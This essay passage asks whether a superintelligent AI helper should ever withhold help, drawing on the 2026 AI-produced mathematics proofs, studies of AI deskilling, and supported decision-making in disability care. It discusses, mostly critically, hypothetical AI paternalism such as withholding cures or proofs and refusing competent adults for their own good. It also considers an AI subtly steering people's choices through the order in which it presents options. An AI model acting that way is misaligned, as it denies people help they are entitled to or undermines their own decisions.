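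Lederman's alien lived long ago and far away. The story becomes a staged lesson if the alien is instead orbiting above London with a crate of penicillin, waiting to see whether humans will discover it themselves. Fleming's achievement would still matter, since the patients would have died without him, but everybody who died of an infected cut while the alien watched would have a serious complaint against it. Now suppose the alien had planned to hand over the crate a year later if Fleming failed. Then Fleming brought penicillin forward by one year, which is still a fine achievement but a much smaller one than he thought. So by Lederman's own standard, a discovery loses most of its value to the world if a helper is ready to supply the same thing, but not if the helper would have let people die.

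Withholding an answer does even less for originality. Once the superintelligence has the proof, no human can be first, whether or not the AI publishes it. People can still find a proof for themselves, but like Ben, they could also do that after publication. Secrecy adds only the false belief that they were first.

Skill suffers much less, because students can learn from a problem even when they know their teacher has the answer. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, say in a declaration that problems set for students are meant to develop the abilities that research needs, as well as to get answers, according to a Chinese report, 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026). But an exercise that students know is an exercise leaves out part of a researcher's training. Knowing that a proof exists is already a valuable hint. In real research nobody knows whether a conjecture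 is true or whether anyone can prove it, and a large part of the skill is knowing when to give up.

A secret exercise would also train that judgement, but it would do serious harm. A mathematician might spend thirty years on a conjecture, turning down other problems and perhaps other careers, because she believed nobody could answer it. If she learned at sixty that the AI had known the answer all along, she would still have her skill and her memories, but she might reasonably feel that somebody else had been deciding what her life was about. She and her colleagues would also start to wonder whether each of the other open problems was really unsolved.

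Lederman doesn't deny that the loss of necessary work might be a real loss. He thinks that meeting other people's needs is good in itself, and compares his grief at losing it with the decline of the village dialects in the Italian valley where his parents-in-law live. Young people no longer speak these dialects, which have words for every stage of a chestnut's life. But he notes that nobody there wants to force the young to stay, and that even the old don't wish to return to a time when meals were less certain. He calls it a strange narcissism to regret the end of other people's diseases because it takes away your chance to be a hero. A superintelligence that kept a disease going for the sake of the people researching it would be indulging that narcissism.

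### The proofs of 2026

Mathematicians have already faced a mild version of this situation. On 21 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that an internal model had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and more than 100 other long-standing problems. OpenAI had begun training the model on 28 August, and it released hundreds of manuscripts on 6 October. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result took, on average, about three hours of computing on its top ChatGPT subscription.

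Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, translate that into very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. At that price, an open problem starts to look like a difficulty somebody could cheaply remove. But they also report that the model produced results on only 372 of the roughly 4,000 major problems it tried, and that OpenAI counted 63 per cent of the 372 as fully solved. The model therefore produced no result on more than nine in ten of the problems, and nobody was leaving those unsolved as a lesson. AI has advanced since then. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, written in December, lists the Generalised Riemann Hypothesis among the AI proofs that have left mathematicians both fascinated and uneasy.

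Many mathematicians were unhappy well before the October release. The Fields medallists published their declaration on 11 September, and Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, explains that they did not consult more widely because the matter seemed urgent. According to 第一财经, the medallists regard solving a problem as a means to understanding and a rough measure of it, and fear that companies which mass-produce answers could destroy the conditions in which ideas develop. The declaration had more than 7,000 signatures by 18 September, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). The same page includes a dissent by Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, who agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but thinks that what counts as understanding has always changed, and that AI is changing it again.

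Willison (2026) quotes Tao's fear that AI is using up good open problems faster than mathematicians can replace them. Tao adds that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now prompt a huge AI effort to solve it first, so researchers may stop sharing promising ideas. They would then be hiding problems from the helper to keep them difficult.

Complaints like these might lead someone to ask developers to withhold solutions, but the mathematicians who advised OpenAI asked for something different. OpenAI had approached several of them about an advisory board, and they instead set up an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members, who include Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten, take no payment and have no power over any company's decisions.

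AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use. If a company does produce significant results, AGMAI wants it to release them as soon as possible, along with the prompts, the estimated cost and the number of comparable problems the model failed to solve. The recommendations draw on more than 600 replies to a survey of mathematicians. Because respondents chose whether to reply, and AGMAI claims only "a clear plurality" in support, the survey doesn't show what most mathematicians think.

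This comes closest to proposing that developers hold back, and it applies before the solution exists. For about two weeks in September and October, mathematicians knew that OpenAI had solutions they couldn't read. The company was working out how to publish them, not staging a lesson, but from outside it looked much like a disclosed exercise. Mathematicians did not welcome it as a chance to find the proofs themselves. Later in October, theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of a mathematical social network, quoted AGMAI's request that OpenAI release another finished result at once. OpenAI had said it was waiting for a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. That version was complete, and AGMAI saw no scientific reason for further delay.

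Announcing a theorem without a proof may be worse than either staying silent or publishing the proof. Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, describes how a mathematician who claims a theorem but doesn't write it up can remove everyone else's incentive to prove it, because whoever fills in the proof gets little credit. Until someone does, nobody else has the proof. If a superintelligence disclosed that it had a proof and left mathematicians to find one as an exercise, the effect would be the same on a much larger scale, unless mathematicians came to value finding proofs for reasons other than credit.

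Others went further than AGMAI. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) says that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done," calls the release a demonstration of power, and urges mathematicians to stop working with the company. *Math after AI* (2026) quotes a writer named Weinreich, who calls for "total opposition to artificial mathematics", including reserving some university posts for mathematicians who avoid AI. Most of these are rules that mathematicians would adopt for themselves, which makes them closer to Suits's games than to staged lessons. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), from 32 mathematicians, instead favors lasting partnerships with industry that put trainees first. OpenAI says it needs to keep testing its models on mathematics to build better tools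 for scientists.

AGMAI's two requests fit together because not looking for an answer preserves more than finding it and hiding it. If no machine has looked, a human who proves the theorem is first, and nobody has to keep a secret from her. The same would be true if a superintelligence left a branch of mathematics alone. If it could find the answers in a moment and held back for people's benefit, the lesson would still be staged, but much less damaging. The AI might also have less control over the lesson, since it can't time its hints as precisely when it hasn't worked out the answer.

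Published proofs also leave people with work that nobody has staged. For papers that no human yet understands, AGMAI separately recommends that companies pay for the work of understanding them but not direct it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have unpacked one such proof, and that one mathematician called its implications "staggering". Lederman thinks that some understanding, perhaps including mathematical understanding, is good in its own right even if something else reached it first. A superintelligence could presumably shorten the work by explaining its proofs very well, but each person would still have to understand them for herself.

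None of this carries over to medicine. A superintelligence that decided not to look for a cure for leukaemia would have nothing to hide, and the researcher who eventually found one would be the first to do so. But the girl with leukaemia would be just as ill as if the AI had found the cure and withheld it.

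## Which lessons still hold

A helper can be permanently superior to people and still fail. The best chess programs beat every human, but they stop working when unplugged. So each of the six reasons for holding back must be judged twice, once for a superior helper that people can always count on and once for a superior helper that may stop, make mistakes or turn against them.

| Reason for holding back | If the helper is reliable | If the helper may fail |
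|---|---|---|
| Practice builds skill | Mostly lapses | Stands, for skills people would need at short notice |
| The helper will die, leave or fail | Lapses | Stands |
| Help is scarce | Weakens | Weakens |
| The helper misunderstands the recipient's situation | Weakens | Stands |
| Reliable help dulls effort | Mostly lapses | Stands |
| Doing things oneself has worth and commands respect | Stands | Stands |

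### Practice and skill

If a superior helper will always be there, most practice means going without good help to learn a skill people never have to use. Even so, a reliable helper would want children to learn to read and reason. A girl who has never learned to follow an argument can't weigh up an offer of treatment, or explain why she would rather do without it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about fractions in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. A calculator can add fractions, but a child who never understands them can't go on to algebra. This argument for teaching children basic skills doesn't justify refusing to help a fifty-year-old chemist with a synthesis.

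If the helper may fail, it matters how much skill people lose, or never gain, by accepting help. Researchers have begun to measure this by giving people an AI and then taking it away.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with nearly a thousand high school students. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the details. The trial ran for four 90-minute sessions at a school in Turkey in late 2023. In each session, a teacher went over a topic, the students worked through practice problems, and then they sat a closed-book exam on similar problems. Some classes practised with only their books and notes. Others had a chatbot much like ChatGPT, which would give answers. A third group had a tutor built on the same model, GPT-4, that was instructed to give hints without giving the answer away.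 Teachers had supplied this tutor with the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes.

The table shows approximate average marks, adjusted for differences between the students.

| Help during practice | Practice problems | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28% | 32% |
| Answer-giving chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Hint-giving tutor | 65% | 32% |

Compared with classmates who had a textbook, students with the chatbot scored 48 per cent higher in practice and 17 per cent lower in the exam. Those with the tutor scored 127 per cent higher in practice and about the same in the exam, so its hints avoided the harm but didn't improve learning. Students with the chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those with the tutor thought they had done better in the exam.

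The exam came straight after the practice, so the trial can't show whether the gap lasted. The chatbot was also poor by current standards. It was right only 51 per cent of the time when the researchers asked it for the answers, though they think copying did more harm than the errors. A better-designed tutor may improve learning. *GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor in Schools Can Improve Learning Outcomes* (2024) reports that, in a randomised trial, high-school students studying English learned more when GPT-4 ran interactive homework sessions for them.

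Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 programmers who had to use a software library that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, that half scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, which the paper reports as a 17 per cent gap. The programmers with AI also hadn't worked significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, perhaps because the programmers without AI had made more errors and had to fix them.

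How people used the assistant seemed to matter a lot. Four programmers who left all the coding to it averaged 39 per cent on the quiz, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65 per cent. But these groups are tiny and nobody assigned people to them, so the seven may simply have been more eager to learn. The whole task also took only about an hour, and nobody's job depended on knowing the library.

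Students and programmers were learning something new, so experienced doctors are a better test of whether help wears away a skill that people already have. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises a study of 19 such doctors at four Polish centres, which introduced AI for spotting growths in the bowel in late 2021. When working without AI, the doctors found adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) in 28.4 per cent of examinations in the three months before it was introduced and 22.4 per cent in the three months afterwards. The comparison wasn't randomised, though. The patients differed somewhat between the two periods, and the study didn't report how long the doctors spent looking.

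A later trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before they used AI and 27.2 per cent after they stopped using it. For inexperienced doctors, the figures were 31.9 and 36.3 per cent. Neither change was statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

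The Polish doctors still used AI in some other examinations, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss of skill may be temporary. But three of the seven inexperienced Norwegians did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and trainees tend to improve over two years anyway, which could hide a loss. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that confirming the effect will take more research. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

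Even if the Polish result is right, it is a weak argument for withholding the AI. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of examinations with AI and 36.7 per cent without, a gain of 8 percentage points. The Polish doctors lost 6 points when they worked without it. If a share *q* of examinations had to go ahead without AI, patients as a whole would do worse only if 6*q* exceeded 8(1 − *q*), that is, if *q* were above 57 per cent. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different patients, and some of the 8 points may reflect doctors doing worse than they used to in the examinations without AI.

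All these researchers measured skill after taking the AI away, so their results apply to cases where a helper fails. The results are little help in deciding how much people should give up in advance to prepare for such a failure. In the mathematics and programming trials, the people who kept learning often got a different kind of help, such as hints and explanations. A helper worried about people's skills could therefore change how it helps before it considers refusing.

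There is little evidence on longer periods. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that companies can see how millions of people use AI but not what they learn, while experiments can measure learning only in small groups. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming website over eight years. Users whose practice records showed stronger signs of a style associated with AI improved more slowly, except those linked to elite contests. The paper suggests that contests which forbid AI select for people who use it to learn rather than to avoid learning. That is plausible, though talented people may also get more out of any tool.

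### Preparing for failure

If the helper is reliable, then by definition we don't need to worry that it will leave or fail. If it isn't, the worry still applies, but that doesn't mean everyone should practise everything.

A superintelligence could fail by stopping, by making mistakes while it carried on, or by turning hostile. If it might stop, people need the skills to stay alive until it comes back or something replaces it. If it might make mistakes, they need to be able to check its work, which is a different skill from doing the work and often an easier one. For example, an editor who couldn't write a novel can still notice a contradiction in its plot. If it might turn hostile, practising everyday skills helps least, because being able to do things like tax returns hardly helps people resist it.

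Aviation shows how to keep a skill without giving up the help. Bastani and colleagues mention that the American regulator recommended that pilots use autopilot less, because they had come to rely on it too much to fly safely if it failed. A small group kept up the skill as part of a job they had chosen, and passengers went on benefiting from autopilot without having to learn to fly. A city could likewise pay a few hundred people to run its water supply by hand for one week a year, and a hospital could practice working without its AI for a day.

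This works less well when a skill takes decades to acquire or has to be widespread. A few hundred people can run a waterworks, but they can't vote or raise children on behalf of a whole country. It also won't work if the specialists can practise only on real patients, who then get worse treatment. For most technical skills, though, practising on simulators and past cases would be enough, and a superintelligence could build very good simulators.

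### Scarcity and mistakes

A superintelligence might be able to design a treatment for everybody in an afternoon, but factories would still take time to make it. Electricity, land and donated kidneys could also stay scarce. Scarcity would therefore be a weaker reason to refuse people, but still a reason. Because a helper might fail, it should also publish its designs while it can.

Aid workers often don't know what a village needs. A superintelligence would make fewer such mistakes, and it could ask. But it couldn't look up what people haven't decided yet. A woman who is unsure whether to move to the coast may have no hidden preference for an AI to discover. Her uncertainty is a reason for the AI to wait for her decision, but it can still tell her what it knows about house prices.

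If the helper may be wrong, ignorance is a stronger reason for caution than it is with human helpers. A mistaken aid official might ruin one irrigation scheme, but a superintelligence that advised every government could make the same mistake everywhere at once, leaving no different scheme for comparison. Wykstra's reply to Rowe, that we shouldn't expect to understand a far wiser being, gives people no way to tell a deep reason from a fault. The sensible response is to test changes on a small scale, keep them reversible and let some places do things differently. This restraint protects people from the helper's errors and ends once the results are known.

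### Effort

Philosophers and economists have long worried that help makes people stop trying. Ellerman quotes John Stuart Mill's test for charity, which is that assistance should not replace a person's "own labour, skill, and prudence" but should only give him a better hope of succeeding by using them. The test makes sense for people who must still earn a living after the charity stops. Taken literally, though, it would rule out a malaria vaccine, since vaccinated people have less need to be prudent about mosquito nets.

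Liu and colleagues measured effort as well as skill in three trials of about 15 minutes each, with 1,222 people in total. In the second trial, which fixed a weakness in the first, people worked on fractions either alone or with an AI that would give them the answers. The researchers then removed the AI without warning. On the last three problems, those who had used it got 71 per cent right, against 77 per cent for the others. They also skipped 10 per cent of the problems, against 7 per cent, though that difference could easily be chance. In the third trial, on reading comprehension, the skipping rates were 8 per cent and 1 per cent, a difference much less likely to be chance.

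In the fractions trial, 61 per cent of the people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they skipped problems more than twice as often as those who had asked for hints. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change how long people expect a task to take, so working alone starts to feel slow. People may instead have skipped problems because they were annoyed at losing the AI and, being paid a flat fee, had nothing to gain by carrying on. The trials tested people immediately, so they can't show whether the effect lasts.

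Liu and colleagues think AI should know when not to help, as a good human mentor does. Such a mentor notices when a student keeps coming back for solutions, and stops supplying them. But she expects the student to work without her one day, and the trials create that situation by switching off the AI. If the AI were always available, giving up on fractions a little sooner would do people very little harm.

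It would harm people more if they also became quicker to give up on things no helper can do for them, such as learning to dance or getting through a bad year in a marriage. That is a reasonable fear even if the helper is perfectly reliable. So far there is little evidence either way, because Liu and colleagues tested people on the same kind of task the AI had helped with.

### Doing things oneself

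A helper has no reason to cut up a healthy adult's dinner, however superior or reliable it is. A man who enjoys building a boat doesn't enjoy it less because a shipyard could build a better one, and most people would rather choose their own friends than have an expert choose them. This reason for letting people do things themselves holds whether or not the helper is reliable. The exception is the satisfaction of being needed, which shrinks as the helper becomes more capable. Lederman was right to grieve for it. An unreliable helper would restore some of it, since the people who kept the waterworks going by hand would really be needed.

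The reason that still holds justifies little refusal, however. People who value doing something themselves can turn down help. Respect requires a helper to accept that, and also to take their requests seriously. The boatbuilder should be able to work all summer without interference and then ask how to stop a leak. People who want to work unaided but can't resist asking can tell the helper to refuse them, as Nora could with her menus.

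### Care that never expects independence

Caring for adults with severe cognitive disabilities is closer to a permanently superior helper's role than parenting or aid is, because parents and donors expect their help to end, while these carers often know that theirs won't.

The philosopher Eva Feder Kittay has written about dependency for decades, drawing partly on her life with her daughter Sesha, who can't speak and needs help with nearly everything. In *Love's Labor* (1999), she argues that dependency is a normal part of human life. Everybody begins as a baby, most people are seriously ill at some point, and many grow frail. She criticises theories that picture society as an agreement among independent equals for leaving out both the people who need care and the people whose own plans suffer because they provide it.

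If Kittay is right, needing help for ever isn't a failure, and a good helper needn't measure its work by how soon it can leave. One chapter of her book takes its title from what a carer told Sesha after trying to get her to do things at the carer's pace: "Not my way, Sesha. Your way. Slowly." The carer slowed down because the pace was Sesha's to set, not to prepare her for living alone. For the same reason, a carer can let a man spend ten minutes on his buttons if he likes doing them, and help him if he holds out his shirt.

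The law on such care has been moving in the same direction. Under guardianship, a court transfers a disabled adult's decisions to somebody else, who is supposed to act in the adult's best interests. Under supported decision-making, the adult keeps the right to decide and chooses people to help. Supporters of a man choosing a flat might explain a tenancy agreement in plain words, visit two flats with him, talk through what he liked about each and tell the landlord which one he has chosen, even if they would have chosen the other.

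The 2006 United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires states to recognise disabled people's legal capacity on an equal basis with others and to give them access to support in using it. In 2014 the committee that monitors the convention said that this support must replace guardianship, not exist alongside it. If serious efforts fail to establish what a person wants, the committee says supporters should follow the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences instead of the person's best interests. Many countries still use guardianship, and critics doubt that it can be avoided in every case, such as when a person is in a coma.

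In 2004, Yudkowsky raised a related worry that an AI extrapolating the wishes of a six-month-old baby, or of someone with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease, might find that they didn't want rescuing in the sense other people would mean. An AI that respected a baby's own volition too literally could turn the baby into something other than a human adult. He preferred to let humanity's shared wishes settle such questions, though he admitted that the answer wasn't obvious. His approach is closer to guardianship, with everybody as the guardian. Supported decision-making stays closer to the wishes a person shows now, which are easier to check.

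As a model for superintelligence, supported decision-making has advantages over parenting. It doesn't require a handover of control or a closing gap in ability, and nobody has to pass a test of readiness. It also answers part of Wikler's challenge. If the world becomes too complicated for ordinary adults to manage alone, they could keep the right to run their lives by getting help. A superintelligence could explain the choices, answer questions for as long as people liked and then carry out what they decided.

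The model depends on other people watching the supporter. A brother who helps a disabled woman with her money might steer her into lending him some. Her friends may notice, and a court can remove him, because they understand money as well as he does. No person would understand a decision as well as a superintelligence advising on it. It could influence almost any decision by choosing which options to mention first, and the people it influenced would feel that they had decided for themselves. A second, independent AI would help, as a second accountant helps by checking the first one's work.

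A superintelligence might also need nothing from anyone, whereas Kittay stresses that carers are vulnerable people who need care in return, and that affection goes both ways. She has objected to philosophers who rank people like her daughter by their mental abilities, so it would be a misuse of her work to conclude that humans would be lesser beings beside an AI. Supported decision-making suits choices that belong to one person. It can guide an AI in helping Ana decide about her treatment, but not in deciding what to do when Ben wants the cure kept secret.

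Parents of a severely disabled child often worry about what will happen to the child after they die. They prepare by looking for other carers, setting money aside and writing down what the child likes, rather than by withholding care so that the child will learn to cope. People who depended on a superintelligence that might fail could prepare in a similar way.

### A few stable rules

A helper that decides case by case has to judge whether a person would be better off struggling. Yudkowsky suggests avoiding these judgements by changing the general conditions of life and leaving the rest alone.

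In *Free to Optimize* he takes the idea from the courts. Judges follow earlier decisions even when they could think of better ones, and he had assumed this was mere respect for the past. He then learned that the purpose was predictability. If people know what the courts will do, they can make contracts and plan their lives. A superintelligence could similarly give people a world with better rules, stable and simple enough for them to use. He says nobody prays for gravity to ignore their aeroplane, because people understand that gravity doesn't adapt to individuals, so they build aeroplanes that work with it.

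He means rules that resemble laws of nature more than regulations. His 2004 essay gives the example of the current rule that people age, weaken, slowly lose neurons and die. He would prefer the opposite. If the rule were instead that bodies repair themselves, a climber would know before she set out that she would recover from a fall, but reaching the top would still be up to her. An AI that decided case by case might catch her one day and let her fall another for the good of her character, and she could never be sure which it would do.

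Public rules would also answer the complaint about Rosa, who couldn't tell from a single gift whether the AI had chosen her final income. With a published rule, she could work out what would have happened if she had earned less. One reader of the essay objected that the AI would still determine people's lives, since it could foresee what each set of rules would lead to. That is partly true, but a few rules give it little control over individuals. Ten rules with two options each give the AI only 1,024 combinations to choose from, too few to settle the separate fortunes of eight billion people in much detail.

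Another reader raised the most serious difficulty, which is that applying the rules people want may itself require intelligence. The rules are simple to state but very complicated to apply. Under the rule "Nobody dies by accident", for example, something has to decide whether a man who drove too fast on an icy road had an accident. If so, people would be living under an alien mind after all, and might find it easier to predict if it at least seemed like a person.

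A reply in the same discussion points out that what is simple for humans may not be mathematically simple. A judge's reasoning is far more complex than the equations of electromagnetism, but people can often predict a judge because they think in a similar way. This is a good answer for rules that use ordinary human ideas, such as keeping promises, but it is only a partial one. The reply concedes that a world containing beings smarter than humans is less predictable even in this sense.

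Tax law illustrates how hard it is to keep rules short. One reader proposed a tax code of about a page, listing rates and a few deductions. Another replied that a single popular American tax credit takes up several pages, and that somebody would still have to define income. Much of the length comes from exceptions that people care about, and they would care about exceptions to a superintelligence's rules too. If a child had a disease that the rule about self-repairing bodies didn't cover, it would be hard to defend refusing to help her because the rules must stay simple.

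A rule could cover her, though, if it let anyone have a known treatment on request. Such a rule is short, easy to understand and not a form of restraint. Under stable rules, an AI can help fully with illness and still leave people to manage their own careers and friendships. These rules are most promising when they settle what help is available and let people decide whether to use it. They are least promising when the AI must interpret a person's circumstances before anyone knows what the rule means.

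Safety rules that an AI builds into the world work badly if the AI may fail. People who had grown up in a world where falls didn't kill would treat that as a fact about falling, just as people now rely on gravity. If the AI stopped, they would go on climbing without ropes. People who depend on a visible helper at least know whom they depend on. People living under the rules would therefore need reminders of what maintains them, and perhaps places to practise living without them.

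Yudkowsky kept these rules out of his initial design partly because they would complicate it and might be hard to remove. He thought people's extrapolated wishes should decide whether to have them. That seems right for rules this far-reaching, although it leaves open how people now alive would check the decision.

### What developers tell their models

AI companies already have to decide when their models should do a task and when they should teach it. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026 and used in training, treats reliance as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, so Claude should normally just write it. The guidance changes if the person has said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in their interest. If someone relies on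 Claude for emotional support, it can give that support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. The constitution also warns against paternalism and moralising.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists human agency among five values, along with faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, and care. Faithfulness to intent is the foundation. The models should serve what people value, within firm boundaries and subject to human oversight, and should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of what people value.

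Anthropic asks what kind of reliance a person would approve of after thinking about it, which is a mild form of extrapolated consent. OpenAI starts from what the person has asked for, as evidence of what they value. The two approaches should lead to the same result in most cases. A user who wants a finished spreadsheet gets one, and a user who says she is studying for an exam gets hints. Neither approach gives a model grounds to refuse to help a competent adult so that humanity can mature.

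The Turkish students show how an assistant could go wrong by relying on either a user's instructions or her satisfaction. They asked for answers, and afterwards they didn't think they had learned any less, so a chatbot relying on either would have kept giving them answers. A better assistant would tell a student what the experiments have found and ask whether she wanted the answer or a hint. She could then make an informed choice, and the assistant wouldn't have to guess what a wiser version of her would choose.

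That works for one person at a time, but it doesn't protect skills that a whole profession needs to keep. Each doctor might sensibly use AI in every colonoscopy, and each patient might sensibly ask for it, until nobody at a hospital was good at working without it. The hospital could set aside some examinations for practice, but doctors might be more likely to miss an adenoma in those. It would have to get the patients' consent first, and it should probably offer them a second look with the AI switched on.
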